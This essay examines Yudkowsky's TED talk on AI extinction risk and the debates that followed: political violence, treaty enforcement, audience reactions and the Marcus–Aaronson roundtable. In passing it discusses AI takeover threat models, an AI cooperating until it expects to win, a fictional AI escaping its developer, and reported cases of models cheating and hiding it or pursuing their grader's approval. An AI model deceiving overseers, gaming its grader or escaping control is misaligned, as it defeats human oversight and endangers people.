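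Whether a somewhat greedy AI would try to take over also depends on how hard that would be. In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (2024), Joe Carlsmith observes that the classic argument assumes an AI so powerful that it could take over very easily and by many routes. Even a slight preference for squiggles might be enough to make such an AI try, but a weaker one would have to weigh the risk of failing and being shut down. Yudkowsky's answer to Anderson's second question therefore depends on his answer to the first, which was vaguer.

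### Whether anything is justified

Anderson's last question was more personal. He said some people in AI worried that Yudkowsky's views were strong enough to make him "a very destructive figure", and asked whether he drew a line anywhere or thought anything was justifiable to stop the outcome he feared.

In the talk, Yudkowsky had proposed an international coalition that would ban large training runs, track all GPU sales and monitor every datacenter. Its members would have to be willing to "risk a shooting conflict between nations" to destroy an unmonitored datacenter in a country that hadn't joined. Answering Anderson, he said that only states and international agreements could achieve this. He said he had not proposed that individuals use violence, and that the "killer argument" against it was "that it would not work."

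This described his position clearly enough, but Anderson had asked where the line was, and "it would not work" doesn't answer that. It doesn't rule out violence for anyone who believes that it would work in their own case. Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable* (2026), thinks this criticism is unfair. He argues that nearly everyone already agrees such violence is immoral, so people who warn against it spend their time on the less obvious point that it is also useless. He says that it would be immoral even if it worked. That is a reasonable defence of Yudkowsky's character, but the answer he gave on stage still falls short. The listener who most needs it has just become convinced that everyone will die, and may feel that ordinary morality no longer applies. The practical argument may well be the one that persuades such a person, but Yudkowsky could have given both arguments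 by adding one sentence.

The question became less hypothetical on 10 April 2026, when somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder. About two years earlier, he had joined the online forum of PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to advanced AI. PauseAI said he had no role in the group and had posted about 34 messages, none of them an explicit call to violence (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home charged*, 2026). *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes gunfire two days later as a second attack on the house, but an OpenAI spokesperson said it was unrelated to Altman.

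The investor Garry Tan, in *From AI Doomerism to Molotov Cocktail*, called the firebombing "the predictable endpoint of an ideology". A great many people have believed for years that AI will cause extinction, and almost none of them has attacked anyone. This is evidence against Tan's claim if he meant that the belief normally leads to violence. Mowshowitz also rejects the charge, but he wants campaigners on his own side to stop calling AI developers murderers, even where they think the word is accurate.

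Yudkowsky published his fullest statement three days after the attack. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026), he admits that he is calling for force, but a kind that is "meant to be predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided." People know what a law forbids and can stay out of trouble by obeying it, but they can't predict when a stranger will attack with a firebomb. The essay also repeats his practical argument that stopping one company, one researcher or even one country's datacenters would not change where AI was heading. But predictability gives him an objection to such attacks that doesn't depend on whether they work, which he had not offered in Vancouver.

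A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* objected that lawful force is not always state force. The reader argued that the English Parliament used force legitimately in its war with Charles I because it was faithful to norms that the Crown was breaking, whatever Parliament's standing as part of the state. The example also bears on Yudkowsky's ban, because a country that never signed the treaty has not accepted its rules. The United Nations Charter generally allows states to use force only in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. Even if such a country could predict that its datacenter would be bombed, and could prevent it by letting inspectors in, it might still see the bombing as an ordinary act of war.

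### Do treaties rest on force?

Yudkowsky told Anderson that all international agreements "tend to ultimately be backed by force", used against both countries that sign and countries that don't, and he called this "a more extreme measure". His general claim about agreements is wrong. If a member of the World Trade Organization loses a dispute and doesn't comply, the most the winner may do is raise tariffs in return. The Paris Agreement on climate change has a compliance committee that must be "non-punitive", and the United States has left the agreement twice without penalty. The 1987 Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, did put pressure on outsiders, but by restricting trade with them in the banned chemicals, and eventually every country joined.

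Nuclear weapons are a better precedent for his proposal, though an imperfect one. Inspectors who find a violation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can report it to the Security Council, which has imposed sanctions on North Korea and Iran. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. But Israel and the United States acted on their own initiative, and the Security Council condemned the 1981 raid. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and built nuclear weapons without being attacked.

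Yudkowsky didn't need the general claim to justify considering force. A country that cheats on a climate agreement adds only its own share of the damage, but Yudkowsky thinks a single hidden training run could kill everyone. A ban with those stakes can tolerate far less cheating than other treaties do, which is a better reason to consider force than anything in the history of trade law. But the countries best able to defy the ban have nuclear weapons. Threatening a datacenter in China is riskier than threatening one in a small state, so in practice the plan depends on the United States and China both joining willingly. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, argued for this on a Carnegie Endowment podcast.

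### The ban and the proposals of 2026

MIRI expanded Yudkowsky's one-sentence proposal into a draft treaty in November 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, perhaps a twentieth of what GPT-4 took, and require monitoring of any chip cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. It would also stop research that led towards superintelligence. Yudkowsky didn't mention restricting research in Vancouver, but it matters because better algorithms let people do more with fewer chips. The ban would have no fixed end date. Yudkowsky doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment in a few years, and has said he would hope to use the time to make humans more intelligent.

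No other proposal under discussion by late 2026 went nearly that far. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, but they did not ask anyone to use those tools yet. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He proposed compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and a government power to block risky training, but rejected a general pause.

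*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals then before Congress. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but none has become law. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, which is too late for Yudkowsky because he thinks the danger begins when the model exists. The SAFE AI Act is closer to his concern because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

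These plans let training continue unless an official finds a reason to stop it, while Yudkowsky would forbid it until someone could show it was safe. He and Amodei both support a power to block training runs, which is more agreement than Yudkowsky seemed to expect in 2023. They differ much more on how long to wait. Amodei would have companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, whereas Yudkowsky had told the audience in Vancouver that six months would not be enough.

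## How the audience and commentators responded

### In the hall

Axios reported that most people in the Vancouver audience raised their hands to say AI excited them, and most also raised them to say it scared them. MediaPost described the crowd as "a little anxious" during the AI session and reported that they laughed nervously when Brockman mentioned Viagra spam.

In the recording of Yudkowsky's talk, people laugh several times, and many stand to applaud at the end. Standing ovations are common at TED, but Cool Hunting reported that only a handful of this audience had stood for Brockman after his live demonstration of ChatGPT.

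Applause didn't necessarily mean agreement, though. The investor who writes VC Cafe called the talk perhaps the most controversial of the conference and its message scary. But he came away from the week's discussion of AI's dangers with a sense that the industry should agree on an ethical code and help regulators set some boundaries. His summary doesn't mention Yudkowsky's proposal to destroy unmonitored datacenters.

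Tim Leberecht wrote in an essay for House of Beautiful Business that he saw "astonished faces" among the 1,800 attendees. The essay also dropped the "if" from Yudkowsky's "we are all going to die". The next day, Leberecht went to a private dinner about AI, where the host asked some 150 guests to raise a hand if they were "only concerned". One person did, and half the room then said they were "only excited".

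The host had asked a different question, so the answers don't necessarily mean the warning had worn off overnight. People in the hall could raise their hands twice, whereas the word "only" in the host's question excluded anyone with mixed feelings, which by Axios' account was most of the TED audience. It is still striking that about 75 people at a dinner on AI claimed to have no concerns at all. Nobody recorded how many of them had heard Yudkowsky, or what they would have answered before the conference.

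The contrast between the speakers seems to have swayed Leberecht more than the argument did. Yudkowsky seemed to him to be grieving already, while the concern of the people building AI "came across as casual". He suspected that their commercial interests were part of the reason.

### The dispute over his delivery

People who already shared Yudkowsky's worry also disagreed about his public speaking. One LessWrong reader, who said they worked in the field because of him, wrote that he was not a good public speaker and should either improve quickly or step aside. The reader feared polarisation, arguing that people who dislike a speaker look for reasons to disagree with him and are hard to win back once they have taken a side. As evidence, the reader said that other commentators kept bringing up Yudkowsky's statements with obvious irritation, but didn't do this with milder advocates such as the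 neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

Another reader questioned what the comparison showed, because Yudkowsky was the most vocal person on the subject at the time and opponents would probably have quoted him most often however he spoke. The critic admitted that this was a problem but thought it did not fully explain the hostility, though neither of them had any data.

The best defence of the delivery started from the ovation. On this view, Yudkowsky showed raw emotion, spoke bluntly and made no visible attempt to gain status, so he fitted the familiar role of a scientist warning of disaster, whom nobody expects to be smooth. A more polished speaker might have lent the idea more prestige, but would also have given the audience a reason to suspect an ulterior motive. The critic called this an excellent point and conceded that the talk, unlike Yudkowsky's other appearances, hadn't sounded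 condescending. Leberecht's impression from the hall also supports the defence, and he had no stake in the forum's dispute.

The laughter bothered several readers. One wondered whether it was incredulous, a sign that Yudkowsky and his audience were too far apart to understand each other. Others thought people were laughing to relieve their discomfort. But Yudkowsky was plainly joking at times. He opened with a joke about being summoned on Friday, imitated a scientist saying "ha-ha, whoops", and pulled a stupid face when Anderson asked about likelihood. One reader pointed out that a rehearsed speaker would have paused at such moments to let people laugh, but Yudkowsky had had no time to practise. Some of the laughter was probably nervous and some a response to the jokes. Yudkowsky can't have caused all of the nervousness, since MediaPost also reported nervous laughter during Brockman's earlier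 interview.

People agreed more about the chess comparison. One reader who would not have recommended the talk to newcomers still thought the Stockfish example worked, because it reminds people how easily a computer beats them and so gives them some sense of facing a much smarter opponent. The reader wanted to drop nanotechnology because it sounds too much like science fiction, and "squiggles" because they make the danger sound like a joke. The reader suggested using sabotaged nuclear plants, engineered viruses or the blackmail of important people instead.

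This is good advice about Yudkowsky's answers to Anderson, where he brought up nanotechnology and squiggles. He mentions neither in the prepared speech, saying only that a smarter entity would find "strategies and technologies" that kill quickly and reliably. Another reader worried that if he were more specific, listeners may get stuck on whether one particular scenario would work. Someone who finds a flaw in the blackmail plan may feel they have dealt with the whole problem.

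Mowshowitz gave his verdict in his weekly newsletter in July 2023, after the official release. He called the talk an excellent distillation and introduction, with nothing new for veterans. That contradicts the reader who wouldn't show it to newcomers, and neither was well placed to know, because both had been familiar with the arguments for a long time. (One forum reader did notice from Anderson's questions that the hall was still wondering how something without a body could hurt anyone, which suggests that the speech had assumed too much.)

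No published study appears to have tested the talk's effect on viewers. The nearest evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), for which the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 participants. Headlines about AI causing a catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about present harms, so a short message can change opinion at least briefly. But the forum was arguing about Yudkowsky as a speaker, which an experiment with headlines can't test. To settle that argument, researchers would have to have Yudkowsky and a more polished speaker deliver the same script, then survey their audiences again weeks later.

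The talk wasn't an immediate hit on TED's website either. VBQ Speakers' *The most popular TED Talks on Artificial Intelligence* ranks the 25 most-viewed as of August 2023, and Yudkowsky's isn't among them. The last talk on the list had about 1.53 million views. However, the ranking leaves out YouTube, and Yudkowsky's talk had been online for only a month. TED's page gives 1,519,061 views for Marcus's *The urgent risks of runaway AI* (2023), from the same session. The subject itself didn't keep talks off the list, since a much older one by Sam Harris about losing control of AI was second with 6.1 million views.

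### The roundtable with Marcus and Aaronson

The most substantial replies came from Marcus and Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist then on leave from the University of Texas to work at OpenAI. The writer Coleman Hughes hosted both men and Yudkowsky on his podcast in early summer 2023, and Aaronson (2023) published the transcript as *Will AI Destroy Us?*.

Aaronson conceded to Yudkowsky that if humanity really gets only one try, "then I think that we're screwed", and Marcus agreed with that conditional. But both questioned whether humanity does get only one try. Marcus expected more than one, and thought it would be very hard to kill everyone, since some people live in Antarctica and some would survive any given pathogen. He was more worried about mediocre AI with too much power, which might, for instance, lead to an accidental nuclear war through misinformation.

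Hughes argued that people would get several tries, because intelligence is like a scale of greys, with no single point where white ends and grey begins. He suggested that the first AI slightly smarter than people might kill five of them at most, and that everyone would learn from it. Yudkowsky replied that by this logic you could hand someone five dollars, see that they didn't steal it, and then trust them with a billion. Aaronson answered that anyone who did steal a billion had probably been dishonest earlier in life, and that somebody should have acted on it. Hughes added that after a ten-thousand-dollar fraud, people build defences and keep improving them until they can stop a billion-dollar one.

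Yudkowsky thinks the trouble begins when an AI is smart enough not to "play its hand early" and cooperates until it expects to win. A useful warning therefore has to come from an AI that is capable enough to try to win but too foolish or hurried to wait. He admitted that this could happen, because an AI might gain nothing by waiting if it expected its successors to have different goals. In his view, the right response would then be to shut everything down.

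Developers have since caught models cheating and covering it up, as in the Claude and o3 results. This is much less serious than an attempted takeover, but it is the kind of early dishonesty Aaronson had in mind, so he and Marcus were right to expect some warnings. Developers have responded with new training and more tests, but nobody has shut everything down. On that point, Yudkowsky's pessimism about people has proved more accurate than his critics' hopes.

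Aaronson also questioned whether a superintelligence would be alone. If GPT-10 turned out to be dangerous, people could defend themselves with GPT-9, which they would already have. Yudkowsky asked why GPT-9 would side with humans and not with GPT-10. Aaronson said he didn't know, and that it might not, but he couldn't see how anyone could be certain. He got "off the train" of Yudkowsky's argument at that point, and so did Marcus. That seems reasonable, because Yudkowsky had given a reason to think the defence could fail, but he needed to show that it almost surely would.

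Marcus sided with Yudkowsky against Aaronson on approval training. Aaronson thought the training gave a model at least a semblance of morality, but that nobody yet knew how far this would carry over to new situations. Marcus called it a fig leaf because users could still trick GPT-4 into giving forbidden answers. Yudkowsky did not want to rely on that argument, because he expected companies to fix such tricks before any AI could kill everyone, without making the AI care.

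### Marcus's scorecard

In April 2024, as the next TED conference opened, Marcus reviewed the previous year's AI talks to see which had held up. He judged that the optimists had done badly. Image generators still struggled with the alphabet, reviewers had panned both Khan's AI tutor and the wearable AI pin that the start-up Humane had shown at the conference, and visual data hadn't stopped models from making things up. He thought Yudkowsky, the pessimist, had done no better, because he had warned that AI was "(inevitably!)" going to kill everyone and so far it hadn't. To Marcus, the "realists", Choi and himself, seemed "best calibrated".

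Marcus conveyed the talk's pessimism accurately, since Yudkowsky said he expected everyone to die, but the word "inevitably" is wrong. Yudkowsky also said in the talk that alignment was solvable with enough time and retries. Marcus had already raised this point with him at the roundtable. Yudkowsky had replied that disaster was certain only "on the present tech", and had allowed that he might be completely mistaken. He thought that with fifty years and unlimited retries, "we'd make it".

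A year without disaster was only weak evidence against Yudkowsky's claim. Suppose that in April 2023 someone gave him a 50% chance of being right and thought that, if he was, there was a 5% chance each year of superintelligence arriving and killing everyone. A quiet year then had a probability of 95% if he was right and 100% if he was wrong, so it should have lowered that person's belief from 50% to 0.475/0.975, or about 48.7%. Three and a half quiet years would have lowered it to about 45.5%. The 5% figure is not Yudkowsky's, since he gave no date and said that nobody could calculate one.

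The realists' claims, by contrast, could easily be checked within a year. Choi said that current models were unreliable, and Marcus said that bad actors would misuse them. The scorecard was therefore bound to favour people who talked about the present.

As of late 2026, Marcus has clearly been right about one prediction. At the roundtable, Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if some language models had stopped making things up by 2025, and Marcus said he would be. Models were still making things up at the end of 2025. Humane also stopped selling its pin that year, which supports Marcus's view too.

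His claims about capability have held up less well. His standard example of language models' shortcomings was that GPT-4 still made illegal chess moves after seeing huge numbers of games. Aaronson told the roundtable that he had spent a year trying without success to get an original scientific insight out of GPT-4, and that he would love to see somebody prove the Riemann hypothesis, even if it was an AI. Alpöge's proof came in November 2026.

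Marcus had also written in 2024 that the world was no closer than a year earlier to a machine with "the wherewithal or the motivation" to wipe out humanity. The first half is very hard to maintain now, as a machine that can do research-level mathematics is surely closer to having the wherewithal than GPT-4 was. The second half is still defensible. The o3 experiment found a model pursuing its grader's approval, and nobody has found one that wants people dead. (Yudkowsky doesn't predict that an AI would want this for its own sake, so his view never depended on finding one.)

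### The book

Yudkowsky set out the argument at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he and Soares published in September 2025. The book became a New York Times bestseller and was endorsed by Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, and the actor Mark Ruffalo, according to *If someone builds it, does everyone die?* (2026) from 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit that shares much of their concern.

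The book also gives Anderson a fuller answer to his first question. Its middle section is a story about an AI called Sable that escapes from the company that made it, acquires money and human helpers over the internet, and eventually releases an engineered virus. This is much closer than sapphire blood cells to what the LessWrong reader had recommended. Even so, Scott Alexander made a similar complaint when he reviewed the book on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. He was sympathetic overall but thought the story read like needlessly dramatic science fiction.

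Some listeners had found the talk too compressed to follow, while Stephen Marche, in the New York Times, found Yudkowsky's later book too full of digressions and compared reading it to being locked in a room with annoying students. The philosopher William MacAskill objected to the book's substance in a short review that called it disappointing. He thought it relied on a weak analogy with evolution and assumed a sudden jump in AI progress without saying so. Marcus and Aaronson had made the second objection to the talk two years earlier, and MacAskill evidently thought the book still hadn't answered it, even with a few hundred pages to do so.

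Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) went further in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, arguing, as the title suggests, that such stories can't be falsified. They founded Mechanize, a company that works on automating labour with AI, and they begin by saying that their critics accuse them of destroying the world. Yudkowsky's position at the roundtable gives their charge some support. A model's behaviour alone can't count against his position, because he takes bad behaviour to mean that training failed to give the model good values, and good behaviour to mean only that it has worked out what people want to see.

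But parts of the argument can be tested. Højmark and colleagues found that o3 focused more on its grader as it was trained on scores. If it hadn't, that would have been evidence against Yudkowsky. Nobody can test the last step in advance, from a model that pursues the wrong thing to a superintelligence that kills everyone. That step seems to warrant much less confidence than the book's title expresses. This doesn't mean the risk is small, since people who expect a superintelligence to be safe can't test their view in advance either.

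Part of the discussion among Alexander's readers was about the ban. One reader defended it as ordinary arms control, in which other countries could bomb a dictator who tried to get GPUs. Another replied that nuclear weapons were the easy case, because seismic instruments can detect a test explosion from the other side of the world. A training run gives off no such signal, which is why Yudkowsky's proposal in Vancouver began with tracking every GPU sale.
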